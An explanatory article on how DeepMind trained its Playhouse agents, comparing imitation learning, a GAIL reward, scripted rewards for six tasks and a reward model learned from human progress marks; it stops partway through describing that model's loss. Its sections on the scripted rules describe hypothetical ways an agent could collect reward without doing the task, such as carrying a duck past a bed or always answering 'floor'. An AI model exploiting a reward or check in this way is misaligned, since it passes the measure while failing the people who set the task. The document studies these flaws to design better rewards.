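# Human-feedback reward models and scripted task rewards in DeepMind's Playhouse agents

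## What were the Playhouse agents, and why did they need a reward?

The Playhouse agents are a series of AI systems that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built between 2020 and 2022. Each controls a character in a simulated 3D house, where a person can type requests or questions to it and watch what it does. The agents first learned by imitating people. In the last study of the series, DeepMind trained them further by reinforcement learning, some with a reward learned from human judgements and others with a reward that a program computed for six simple tasks. The agents with the programmed reward did well on those six tasks but badly with people, while the agents with the human-derived reward improved both on the tasks and with people. How much that result proves depends on how each reward was made and why anyone would learn a reward when a program can compute one.

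### A request that no obvious program can score

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking an agent "to set a cup down near you". Because a simulator tracks where every object is, a programmer could measure the distance from the cup to the person and count anything under a metre as a success. But the programmer would have to decide whether a metre is near enough, and whether the cup counts if it lies on its side or sits on a shelf behind the person's back. The program would also have to recognise the request in all the wordings people might choose, accept all the reasonable ways of carrying it out, and ignore irrelevant details such as the cup's colour.

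Making the rule stricter doesn't obviously help. *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), Google DeepMind's plain-language account of the project, gives the example of a request to put a ball "close to the box". A ball inside the box is as close as it can get, but that is probably not what the speaker wants.

This is a problem because reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, depends on a numerical score called the reward. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The policy here is a neural network that takes in what the agent has seen and read and gives a probability to each action it could take next. Go and StarCraft have a ready-made reward, since a few lines of code can determine who won, but there is none for an agent carrying out a stranger's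 typed requests in a house full of toys.

### The Playroom, the Playhouse and the people in them

DeepMind built the first version, the Playroom, in the Unity game engine. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes an L-shaped room that the simulator generates afresh for each episode, with its longest walls between 6 and 10 metres. The simulator puts two to four pieces of furniture against the walls and scatters small objects, such as rubber ducks, teddies, mugs and toy helicopters, over the floor and furniture. These objects come in ten colours and three sizes. The corner of the room blocks some of them from view, so the agent has to search for them. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Playhouse, which joins several such rooms (a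 living room, a pantry, a bathroom) into one randomised house. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) still lists the Playhouse among the training environments for a later Google DeepMind agent.

Each episode has two players. The setter looks around and then types an instruction or a question, and the solver carries it out or answers. To get training data, the team hired contractors to play both parts. Partners sat apart so they could communicate only through the game, and they swapped roles every half hour.

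The researchers showed the setter a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", sometimes with a modifier such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter turned this into a request that suited the room. The prompts were a compromise between free choice, which might have led players to settle into a few favourite requests, and fixed scripts, which would have required the researchers to think of everything people might say. For the Playhouse, the team added free-form episodes with no prompt. One setter in that data asked the solver to take any object and knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock, "or somewhere near it".

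| | Playroom (2020) | Playhouse (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Space | One L-shaped room | Several adjoining rooms |
| Episode length | Up to 2 minutes, 55 seconds on average | 5 minutes |
| Recorded episodes | 610,608 | 310,075, of which 275,676 for training |
| Different things setters typed | 320,144 | 778,808 |
| Setter instructions per episode | Usually one | 3.98 on average |

The Playhouse recordings total 2.94 years of play. In them, setters typed 778,808 different instructions, too many to write a reward check for each one by hand. Writing a check for each *kind* of instruction would run into the same problem as the cup example.

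One recorded Playroom episode shows how loosely success could be defined, even between two people. The setter, prompted to ask for something to be lifted, looked at a red toy aeroplane and typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver found a blue keyboard beside the table and lifted that. The team reasonably counted the episode as a success because the keyboard fitted the words, but a program that checked for the object the setter had in mind would have marked it as a failure.

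The agent received roughly what a human player did, the chat and a first-person view of the room, but its view was a colour image of only 96 by 72 pixels. It had no map or list of objects. In the Playroom, it chose 15 actions a second from a set that mimicked keyboard and mouse controls: turn the view, walk, grab or let go. It could also speak, one word at a time, from a vocabulary of about 550 words. In the Playhouse, it could also rotate, push or pull an object it was holding.

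### Why the team imitated people first

If no program can supply the reward, a person can do so by watching the agent and judging whether it did what was asked. The team accepted this in principle from the start but put off doing it for two years.

An untrained agent moves at random and speaks nonsense, so it rarely succeeds. If it succeeds once in 1,000 trials, a judge must watch about 1,000 trials before giving a mark that differs from the rest. Until the marks differ, they carry almost no information about which behaviour to encourage. A yes-or-no verdict can carry up to one bit of information when success and failure are equally likely, but at most about 0.011 bits when only one trial in 1,000 succeeds.

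Judges could instead compare two failures and say which was less bad, a method that had already worked in simpler settings. The team thought learning would still stall. It based this on the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap between an expert and an agent as a sum over the situations that the *expert* tends to reach. Each situation adds to the gap to the extent that the expert is more likely than the agent to choose the better action. A novice hardly ever reaches these situations, so it gets almost no feedback in them. For example, if it never stands in front of the right shelf holding the right duck, it cannot learn what to do there. The lemma also suggests a solution, because the gap is zero if the agent gives every action the same probability as the expert does.

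That is what behavioural cloning (BC) aims at. The training program feeds the network a recorded episode, moment by moment, and at each step asks how much probability the network gave to the action that the person in fact took. The loss to be minimised is

loss = −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, o₀ to oₜ are the images and text up to then, and π is the policy. A step where the network gave the person's action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one where it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The agent does not act at all during this training, and no one has to say what success is. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey, credits demonstrations with capturing behaviour that is hard to specify, and its example is how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

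The team called the product a behavioural prior, meaning roughly sensible behaviour that judgements could later refine. A small experiment from 2020 supports this order. It used a single task, putting a named object on the bed, for which the team had 40,498 successful human episodes. An agent trained only by reinforcement, using a learned reward described below, never did better than its random starting point. Adding the same reward to behavioural cloning gave reasonable results. That reward did not come from human judges, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rewards that do, but it fits the claim that a reward is better at reshaping existing skills than at creating new ones.

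### Where imitation runs out

A cloned agent learns which actions people are likely to take, regardless of whether those actions are good. The recordings contain misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention, and the loss trains the agent to predict these as accurately as it predicts skilled actions.

The loss also weights every step equally. As Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, a step of doing nothing counts as much as the grasp the whole task depends on, which may happen only once. Players in the Playhouse data stood idle for 69% of the time on average. An agent can therefore predict what people do very well on average and still fail at the step that matters most to the task.

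Small errors can also compound. When the agent reaches for a duck and misses, it ends up standing where no demonstrator stood and seeing what no demonstrator saw, so its next guess is likely to be worse. In a task of 859 steps, the average for solvers in the Playroom, an agent that slips once in 1,000 steps would lose less than one step per task if each slip affected only its own step. If a slip ruined every step after it, the expected loss would be about 280 steps. The 2020 team cited the general form of this worst case, in which the loss grows with the square of the episode's length.

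Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss, which DeepMind used, can avoid the quadratic growth when the expert behaves deterministically and the network can represent the expert's policy. They also found that the quadratic term can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random, as people surely do. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities such as motor forces. The Playhouse agents picked from discrete options, even for mouse movements, so the exponential result probably doesn't apply to them. None of these proofs measures how badly compounding errors hurt these particular agents.

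In 2020 the team compared agents trained by cloning alone with agents that had also practised in the Playroom for a reward. The agents with practice were better at doing what people asked, even though they were worse at predicting what people did in held-out recordings.

### The first learned reward: looking human

The reward in that comparison came from a method called generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It uses a second network, the discriminator, which receives about a second of play at a time, together with the setter's instruction, and estimates the probability D that the clip comes from a human solver and not from the agent. The agent's reward at each step is

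r = −ln(1 − D)

so a clip that the discriminator puts at 90% likely to be human earns about 2.3, an even guess earns 0.69, and a clip at 10% earns 0.1. The two networks train together. As the agent gets harder to tell from a person, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, and the reward shifts with it.

Because the agent collects this reward while it acts, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes, which it can't learn from cloning. If it misses the duck and ends up somewhere people never go, the reward is low, and it can get more by returning to a situation more typical of human play. DeepMind also kept the cloning loss, so the agent continued to copy human actions while it was rewarded for reaching situations like those people reach.

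The discriminator could have learned to tell people from agents by an irrelevant detail, such as a patch of pixels of a certain shade. To prevent this, the team randomly cropped, rotated and sheared the images, and also trained the discriminator to tell whether an instruction and a view belonged together. These precautions seem to have worked at least in part. In one episode, the setter asked for a white robot to be put on the bed, and the reward rose when the agent found it and again when the agent set the robot down. The team then re-ran the discriminator on the same video but changed the robot's colour in the instruction to one that no robot in the room had, and most of that reward disappeared. With both instructions, the reward was also high at the very beginning, when the agent was waiting to be told what to do and looked much like a person waiting.

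The discriminator received no labels showing whether any task had succeeded. It had learned that certain things tend to come into view when people hear "white robot" and "bed". That often coincides with success, since people usually succeed, but an agent would earn the best possible score by behaving indistinguishably from the contractors, including their lapses.

To measure how far this got them, the team had raters watch recordings and mark each as successful or not, with around 10,000 marked episodes per agent. The raters passed plain behavioural cloning 20.1% of the time as a solver. They passed human solvers more than 90% of the time. The agents in between differed by one ingredient each:

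- Adding two auxiliary training tasks, in which the network had to match instructions to views and name the coloured objects in sight, brought the rate to 37.3%.
- Adding the GAIL reward, with a second copy of the agent playing the setter, brought it to 46.8%.
- Replaying recorded human setters in half of the practice episodes (setter replay) brought it to 57.0%.

In live play, with a person as setter, the best agent reached 59.0%.

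The largest gain, 17 points, came from better perception and involved no reward. GAIL added about ten points. Setter replay added about ten more without changing how the reward worked. It let the agent practise on requests that people had made, whereas previously the agent had only the often garbled requests generated by a copy of itself. The team trained only two runs of each agent, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Still, the source of the practice requests seems to have mattered about as much as the reward, which complicates comparing two later agents that differ in both.

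### From imitation to judgement: the four papers

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, published in December 2020, provided the Playroom, the language games and an imitation agent that succeeded a little over half the time. It also included a first attempt at automating the raters, using a network trained to predict their verdicts on instruction-following episodes. The team suggested that agents might one day train directly on this network's output, but it was not yet good enough. On the best agent's episodes, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

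The 2021 paper made the imitation agent much better, perhaps surprisingly, by removing parts of its training. The new agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), did not use GAIL or practise in the simulator. It also did not use the simulator's internal data about which objects were in view, which one of the 2020 auxiliary tasks had relied on. It learned by behavioural cloning and one self-supervised task, in which it had to tell whether an image and a piece of text came from the same recording.

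In MIA, an image network turns each frame into 432 small patches of features. A transformer, a network that relates the items of its input to one another, combines the patches with the words of the chat. Its output goes to a memory network, which carries information from earlier in the episode and feeds separate modules for movement and speech. MIA takes in a new frame only 3.75 times a second and plans eight movements from each. It performed worse without this eight-step planning, though the team could only guess why. Removing the matching task also made it worse. The network has about 57 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

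People rated MIA successful in just over 70% of live interactions, which is 75% of the rate for human solvers. (The paper's abstract gives 75% as the success rate, which seems to be a mistake.) This result isn't directly comparable with the 59% from 2020, because the house, the data and the tasks had all grown. In a fairer comparison, MIA was trained on the old Playroom data and beat the older cloning agent by 20% on average on simple scripted tests, although the older agent could learn from the simulator's private information. MIA also needed only about an hour of demonstrations to learn what "clear" means when said of a table, which is some evidence that imitation had produced a useful prior for further learning.

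Live testing was slow and noisy, and the automatic scores did not track its results well. In May 2022, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* added the Standardised Test Suite, a fixed set of recorded situations. Each agent continues them on its own, and people judge the results afterwards.

In the November 2022 paper, the team used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a step it had put off in 2020. People interacted with an imitation agent built like MIA, and raters marked the moments where it got closer to its goal or further from it. The team trained a reward model on those marks and used the model's output as the reward. For comparison, the team also trained an agent on rewards from six scripted tasks, where a program could decide whether the task was done.

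## What did a scripted reward check, and what did it miss?

The six scripted tasks began in 2020 as a way to test whether an agent was improving without paying people to watch it. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* called them scripted probe tasks, and none of its agents trained on the scores. DeepMind first used such tasks as a reward in 2022.

Such a program writes the request itself, so it doesn't have to understand language. It chooses a type of object, like a duck, and fills the gap in a fixed sentence such as "Lift an X". This gives it an exact record of what the request means, and the simulator supplies the position of every duck in the room. If a person typed the request instead, the program would still have the positions, but it would have no record of what the request meant.

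### The six rules

These are the rules from 2020:

| Task | Template | The score is one if | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | "Go near the X" | the agent comes within 1 metre of X (an object, a piece of furniture or a landmark such as a door) | 30 seconds |
| Lift | "Lift an X" | the agent raises an X above 1 metre without first picking up anything else | 2 minutes |
| Position | "Put an X near a Y" | any X is within 1 metre of any Y at any time step | 2 minutes |
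| Colour | "What colour is the X" | the agent's first answer is on the list of accepted colours | 2 minutes |
| Exist | "Is there an X in the room" | the agent's first answer is the right "yes" or "no" | 2 minutes |
| Count | "How many X are there in the room" | the agent's first answer is the right number, from zero to five | 2 minutes |

In every other case the score is zero, so an agent that carries the right duck most of the way to the bed scores the same as one that never moves. The simulator rearranges the room for each episode and waits up to ten seconds before it shows the request. In Go, that delay can leave the agent only about 20 seconds to find its target. In Position, the program first checks that no X is already within a metre of a Y, because otherwise an agent could succeed by standing still.

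The 2020 rules are the best available guide to what the later programs rewarded, but the 2022 reward may not have followed them exactly, and some of the numbers may have been different. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* moved the six tasks into the Playhouse without restating the distances or time limits, and *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* refers readers to the 2020 paper for details. But the wording had changed by then, from putting X "near" Y to putting it "next to" Y. One example from 2021 asks for a duck "on top of the table", which a 1-metre rule can't check because a duck under the table would also pass.

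### A duck near a bed

Suppose the program asks the agent to put a duck near a bed. The Position rule amounts to this:

score = 1 if d(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ 1 m for some duck x, some bed y and some time step t within the limit; otherwise 0

where d is the distance between the two. The cases below are deductions from this rule, and DeepMind did not report agents behaving this way.

In the first case, the agent picks up a duck at one end of the room and carries it towards the window. On the way it passes 80 centimetres from the bed. The condition holds at that step, so the episode ends with a score of one. A person watching would say the agent hadn't put the duck anywhere yet. If it went on to drop the duck by the window, the person would call that a failure, but the episode ends before then.

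In the second case, the agent releases the duck on the floor 1.1 metres from the bed. The condition never holds, so the score after two minutes is zero, even though most people would probably accept that distance as near in a room with walls up to 10 metres long. At 0.9 metres the score would have been one, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

The result also depends on where the program measures from, which the 2020 paper doesn't specify. If it measures from the centre of a bed two metres long, a duck touching the foot of the bed is right at the limit.

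A programmer could fix the first case by requiring that the agent has let go of the duck and the duck has stopped moving, but this wouldn't fix the second. Raising the limit to 1.5 metres would fix the second case as described, but it would also accept ducks that some people would call too far away. Without the first fix, the higher limit would also count more ducks that were only moving past.

Lift is stricter about mistakes than Position. As soon as the agent picks up anything that isn't an X, the episode ends with a score of zero. Without a rule like this, an agent could pick up every object in turn until one scored. Position has no such rule, so an agent may carry a teddy and a mug to the bed without penalty before it tries the duck. People might well be stricter about Position, because someone who lifts the wrong toy, notices and swaps it has still done what you asked, while someone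 who leaves two wrong things by the bed has made a bit of a mess.

Position may be easier to pass by accident than Lift. In the 2020 results, one agent received no language input, so it couldn't know what the program had asked for. It scored 0.04 on Lift but 0.12 on Position, the latter about a third of the best agent's score. This is only weak evidence about the rule, because the two tasks differ in other ways too.

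### How people scored

The team also had people play the six tasks under the same conditions as the agents. The table gives the share of episodes with a score of one. The best agent in the table combined imitation with the GAIL reward and setter replay, and the last column shows results for a cloning agent with no visual input.

| Task | People | Best agent | Agent without vision |
|---|---|---|---|
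| Go | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Lift | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Position | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Colour | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Exist | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Count | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

People averaged 0.80 on tasks that a small child could do. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* explains this partly by saying that people's idea of when they had finished did not always match the program's criteria. The players got no feedback on whether they had succeeded, so they could not learn the 1-metre threshold. The pattern across tasks mostly fits this explanation. People did worst on Position, which depends on a distance threshold, and next worst on Colour, which depends on a list of accepted words. They did best on Lift, where there is little to disagree about once the right object is in the air.

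It probably isn't the whole explanation, because people also make mistakes. A yes-or-no question about whether a duck is in the room leaves little to interpret, and people still got one in five wrong. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports a later review of 100 human attempts at Playhouse tasks that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault, for making no attempt (25), being clumsy or inattentive (19), running out of time (13) or having trouble with the controls (2). If the 2020 players were similar, ordinary error accounts for a good part of their missing 20 points, but we can't separate the two causes from the scores alone.

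In the other 41 attempts, the problem was in the judging. Raters made plain mistakes in 11 and were very strict in 15, and the remaining 15 were ambiguous. Raters disagreed about shades of pink and off-white, and some rejected a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides. So human judges don't definitively settle what counts as success either, though their disagreements vary from person to person, while a program repeats the same error every time.

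The last column of the table is a useful check on the agents. In Count, the best agent scored exactly the same as one that could see nothing. The right answer is usually zero, one or two, so guessing does fairly well, and the score is no evidence that the best agent was counting. Exist has about as many "yes" as "no" answers, so guessing earns about 0.5, and a score of 0.72 is only about 0.22 better than guessing.

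### What the scripts did well

This kind of check is easier and cheaper to run with scripts than with people. The team typically ran 1,000 episodes per task and could do so for every agent, including those it had trained without visual or language input. It tracked the average score during training and used the scripts to decide which training run to keep and when to stop. Because each task tests one main skill, a low score also suggests where to look for the problem.

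Scripts also made some careful experiments possible. One tested whether an agent could handle a combination of colour and object that it had never encountered. The researchers removed all orange ducks from the training rooms and recordings, which meant discarding about 23,000 episodes, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. They then asked the agent to lift an orange duck in rooms that also contained other ducks, and to name the colour of an orange duck when it was the only duck in the room. The agent did almost as well as one trained without the restriction.

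In another experiment, the researchers held back some of the recordings in which people asked for something to be put, placed or positioned somewhere. An agent trained on an eighth of these recordings, plus all the recordings of other requests, reached 60% of the full Position score. An agent trained on the positional recordings alone reached 7%. Skills such as finding and grasping objects had evidently carried over from other requests.

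The flaws in the Position rule matter less in this comparison because the same rule applied to every agent. Even if 1 metre is a little too strict, the threshold is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 60% against 7%. The flaws matter more when an agent is trained on the score, because the algorithm then reinforces any behaviour that scores a one, including carrying a duck past a bed.

### Why the scripts kept needing repair

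Even for these six tasks, the scripts took significant effort to create and needed continuous refinement afterwards, according to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. The team also could not tell, before writing a script, whether its scores would match people's judgements.

Even a seemingly simple task like lifting requires the programmer to choose a height and decide whether it should depend on the object. A metre may be reasonable for a mug, but someone who gets a table a few centimetres off the floor has lifted it. The 2020 script limited lifting instructions to small movable objects, which avoided this problem.

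Colour was harder to check. The Playhouse agent MIA scored low on it, but the team didn't conclude that MIA was bad at colours, because the programmers hadn't anticipated every valid answer. An agent might reasonably call the same object "blue", "light blue", "cyan" or "sky blue". Accepting more words helps up to a point, but each addition may also let a wrong answer through. In a separate check on setters' language in 2020, the team treated "turquoise" as "blue", but the Playroom's ten object colours included aquamarine, and plenty of people would call an aquamarine duck turquoise.

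The script for Count was wrong at first, even though the task has a single right number. When the team later corrected it, scores moved by up to 30%. MIA beat the older cloning agent by 20%, so an error in the script could change scores more than a real improvement in the agent.

Some requests can't be scored by a script at all. The team's example is "what are you looking at right now", which was close to one of its standard prompts for setters. The simulator could list everything in view, and a program could accept any answer that named something on the list, but an agent could then say "floor" every time and nearly always be correct. A person asking the question expects to hear about something noticeable, such as the teddy on the bed, and might be just as happy with "a very untidy room" or "you". To score these answers, the program would need a measure of what is worth mentioning, which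 the simulator's data doesn't provide.

The 2021 paper warned that flaws like these in a reinforcement learning reward would make agents less robust and less natural. The scripted-reward agent's trouble interacting with people is consistent with that warning.

### What people typed instead

The 2022 paper prints the 162 human requests in its Standardised Test Suite, including their spelling mistakes. They are harder than average because they come from episodes in which the team had told people to challenge the agent. But many are clearly versions of the six tasks, and they show what a program would need to score such requests.

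| Task | Template | A person's request | What the program would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | "Go near the X" | "Stand in between two chest which are in front of me" | The setter's position and line of sight, and a test for "between" |
| Lift | "Lift an X" | "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom" | A list of things that fly, and a decision on whether a toy bird is one |
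| Position | "Put an X near a Y" | "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object" | A way to work out that this probably means a hairdryer and a chair |
| Colour | "What colour is the X" | "What is color of chest which is near me" | A way to tell which chest the setter means |
| Exist | "Is there an X in the room" | "Is there a musical instrument in play room" | A list of which objects are instruments |
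| Count | "How many X are there in the room" | "Count the pointy objects in the living room" | A decision on how pointy an object has to be |

Each gap in a template takes the name of an object, but people often described an object by its use, shape or place. One setter wanted "eatables" from the pantry. Another referred to what was presumably a potted plant as "the object we pore water to". A programmer could easily add a list of edible objects, and then a list of things that people water, but could only add each list after someone had thought of the description.

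The requests also contain spelling errors, such as "wardrode", "small bjects" and "opposit eto me". In 2020, a spelling corrector replaced most such errors with known words before the text reached the agent ("aeroplain" became "airplane"). The templates contain no errors, so a good score on them doesn't show whether an agent can cope with typing mistakes.

Many requests don't correspond to any of the six tasks. More than 30 of the 162 ask for a row, a tower, a triangle or some other arrangement, such as a triangle of cushions on the bedroom floor. Any three cushions that aren't in a straight line form a triangle, so a purely geometric test would accept almost any three cushions dropped on the floor. To match the setter's intent, the program would need limits on how uneven the sides could be and how far apart the cushions could lie, and different limits for a tower of books or a circle of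 toys. The 2020 paper lists 17 original prompts in full, and 11 of them have no script, including those for bringing an object, touching one object with another and saying where something is. An agent could therefore do well on Lift and Position without being able to say where an object is.

A few requests have no obvious success condition. One setter told the agent to "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", although the agent can't eat. It might pick up two pieces of fruit and hold them close, or reply that it can't eat, and a person could reasonably accept either. A program could do the same only if someone had foreseen the request and decided beforehand which responses to accept.

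## How were human judgements turned into a reward?

As a first step, DeepMind trained a network in 2020 to predict raters' verdicts. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls it an evaluation model and suggests that it could supply a reward, help remove poor demonstrations and help choose between training settings. The team used it only to evaluate agents.

### Predicting whether an episode succeeded

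The evaluation model took the setter's instruction and 32 frames, spaced evenly from the instruction to the end of the recording, and output the probability that the solver had succeeded. The team trained it only on recordings of people playing with other people. When several raters had judged the same episode, the team used the majority verdict as the label.

People rarely failed in these recordings. Raters passed 93.27% of the instruction-following episodes, so a network could be right 93% of the time by always predicting success. The team therefore put equal numbers of successes and failures into each training batch and measured balanced accuracy, on which always predicting success does no better than guessing. The team also trained the network to detect when a successful episode had been paired with another episode's instruction. This extra task raised the model's validation score, which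 combined its balanced accuracy on human and agent episodes, by 3.38%.

The finished model had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% on human solvers but only 62.5% on the best agent. Additional human raters reached 90.2% on a mix of human and agent episodes. Timing probably explains part of the model's drop in accuracy on the agent. Human players stopped soon after they succeeded, so success usually came near the end of a recording, whereas the agents' episodes ran for a fixed time and success tended to come earlier. Agents may also have failed in ways that no person in the training data had.

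Even so, the model's estimate of each agent's overall success rate was close to the raters', with an R² of 0.923 across agents (1 would be a perfect fit). This is possible because errors on individual episodes can cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 57 of 100 episodes, and the model marks 38 of those successes and 18 of the 43 failures as successful. It counts 56 successes, only one fewer than the true number, even though 37 of its 100 judgements are wrong and its balanced accuracy is 62%.

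Errors that cancel out do little harm to a ranking of agents, but they do more harm in a reward because the agent learns from the individual verdicts. In this example, 18 of the 56 rewards would go to failures, and training would reinforce whatever the agent had done in them. A single verdict also doesn't show which actions led to the result. That would be a bigger problem in the Playhouse, where a five-minute episode contains about four instructions.

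An early version of the model for questions and answers did clearly worse, overestimating how often agents answered correctly. The team attributed this to the small number of wrong answers in the human recordings. A better reward would need more examples of failure, preferably by agents, and some indication of when things went right or wrong.

### Marking progress and mistakes

In the 2022 study, raters switched from judging whole episodes to judging individual moments. They watched each episode from the solver's point of view, with the dialogue alongside, and moved the mouse left or right to run the video backwards or forwards. When they saw clear progress towards the current instruction, or a clear mistake, they clicked on that moment and marked it positive or negative.

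*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the guidance given to raters, whose example is a request to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom. Raters might give a positive mark when the solver picked up the duck, when it moved into the bedroom and when it placed the duck on the shelf. They might give a negative mark if it picked up something else, wandered into another room, put the duck down in the wrong place, said something irrelevant or knocked over other objects.

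Raters' marks give an agent credit for partial progress, which the scripts never did. If an agent dropped the duck a little too far from its target, a rater would probably give it a positive mark for picking up the duck and a negative one for dropping it. Raters could also mark an agent down for making a mess, which none of the six scripts checked for.

The guidance was also ambiguous. If the duck is in the pantry, an agent that starts in the bedroom has to leave to fetch it, but a rater who took the guidance literally would mark leaving as a mistake. Most raters presumably used common sense here, which a script can't do.

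The team asked raters to mark every utterance. If the setter asked whether there was a purple rocket in the room, and there was, then "no" earned a negative mark and a later "yes" earned a positive one. Relevant questions also earned a positive mark, such as when the solver asked whether "the ball" meant the white one or the red one. The scripted question tasks accepted only the agent's first answer, so they would have scored such a question as a failure.

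Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. If every episode ran for the full five minutes, that is one mark every 21 seconds, across about 3.5 years of play. Google DeepMind says people and agents interacted for more than 25 years in total during the project, so the raters saw only a fraction of what the team recorded.

Most episodes had a single rater, and the average was 1.2, so there was usually no majority vote to correct a rater's mistake. Mistakes were probably common, since in 2020 individual verdicts on human solvers agreed with the majority only 87.6% of the time, even though those raters just had to say whether an episode had succeeded. But errors by different raters partly average out when a network trains on hundreds of thousands of episodes, and using fewer raters per episode let the team cover many more requests and rooms.

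### Where the episodes came from

The raters marked three kinds of recordings. One kind showed two people playing together, which gave long stretches of competent behaviour. Another showed a person giving instructions to an imitation agent, which gave examples of the mistakes agents actually make. The 2020 evaluation model had lacked such examples.

The remaining recordings involved two people and an agent. One person played the setter, and the other, called the co-pilot, watched from the agent's point of view. When the agent was clearly failing, the co-pilot took control of its body, finished the task and handed control back. During a takeover, the software blocked the agent's own movements and speech. It also fed the agent the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own, so that its memory would match what its body had just done.

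These takeover episodes are useful because they show a failure and its correction in the same house, under the same instruction, often within a minute or so. A reward model that trained only on good human play and bad agent play might learn to tell people from agents by their style of movement, much as the GAIL discriminator did. In a takeover episode, the same body does both the wrong thing and the right thing. (It still moves differently when a person controls it, so this only reduces the problem.)

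DeepMind took its training signal from the marks that raters added later, not from the takeover itself. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, has since used the moment when a person interrupts a robot as evidence about which earlier moments that person preferred.

### Why raters did not compare whole episodes

A mark is only a click at a point in time, and reinforcement learning needs a number at every step. The standard way to get numbers from human judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook treatment, explains, the model assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If the scores of two items are U(A) and U(B), then

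probability that a judge prefers A to B = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. To train a network on this model, a programmer has it score both items and uses −ln σ(U(preferred) − U(rejected)) as the loss. The loss is small when the preferred item scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores much lower.

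With a language model, the two items are usually answers to the same prompt, which people can read side by side. The equivalent in the Playhouse would be two recorded episodes, but these differ in almost everything, including the layout of the house, the conversation and the tasks. If one agent fetched a mug after a clumsy minute of searching and another got two-thirds of the way through building a tower, a rater would have no obvious way to decide which had done better. DeepMind described this as comparing apples with oranges.

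The team considered making the episodes more alike by restoring the same starting state and asking people to have the same interaction twice. This can work for short tasks, but in a long interaction a small early difference changes what the setter says next, and after a few minutes the two episodes may have little in common. The team also wanted a method that could work for robots, and it is tedious to put a real kitchen back exactly as it was.

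DeepMind could also have asked raters for a score out of ten at each moment. But one rater might give a seven where another would give a five, and earlier researchers had disagreed about whether to treat such a score as a reward for the latest action or as a prediction of how well the whole task would go.

It is debatable whether comparing items from different prompts is a serious problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't mathematically require the two items to share a prompt. The model is often applied to sports players, who face many different opponents. The paper also argues that comparisons across prompts can be more informative, because the items tend to differ more in quality and judges are more likely to rank them correctly when the difference is large.

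That argument is about language models, and it represents a judge by a single number, their sensitivity to a difference in quality. DeepMind was in effect worried that people would be much less sensitive when the two episodes had nothing in common. This seems plausible for five minutes of open-ended play, but the team based it on experience with the Playhouse rather than a measured comparison of the two methods.

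### Comparing moments within one episode

DeepMind's solution was to compare moments within the same episode. If a rater gave a positive mark, the team took this to mean that the rater preferred the situation after it to the one before. A negative mark meant the reverse. Both situations occurred in the same house, under the same setter, so the rater never had to compare unrelated tasks. The team called this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model, borrowing "inter-temporal" from economics, where it describes choices between outcomes at different times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups it with reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse to show how well things are going.

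The IBT network takes in everything the solver has seen and read from the start of the episode up to time t, and outputs one number, the utility U. It needs this history because a single image of an agent holding a duck doesn't show whether anyone asked for a duck.

The paper's one-line formula for the loss is confusing, because it lacks the usual minus sign and puts the two utilities in an unexpected order. Its pseudocode is clear, though. The training program takes a marked episode and goes through every pair of moments in it. Call the utility at the earlier moment u₁ and at the later moment u₂. The loss then depends on which marks lie between them:

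| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(u₂ − u₁) | Raises the later utility relative to the earlier one |
| Only negative | −ln σ(u₁ − u₂) | Lowers the later utility relative to the earlier one |
| None | C × (u₂ − u₁)² | Pulls the two utilities together |
| Both kinds | No loss | The program skips the pair |

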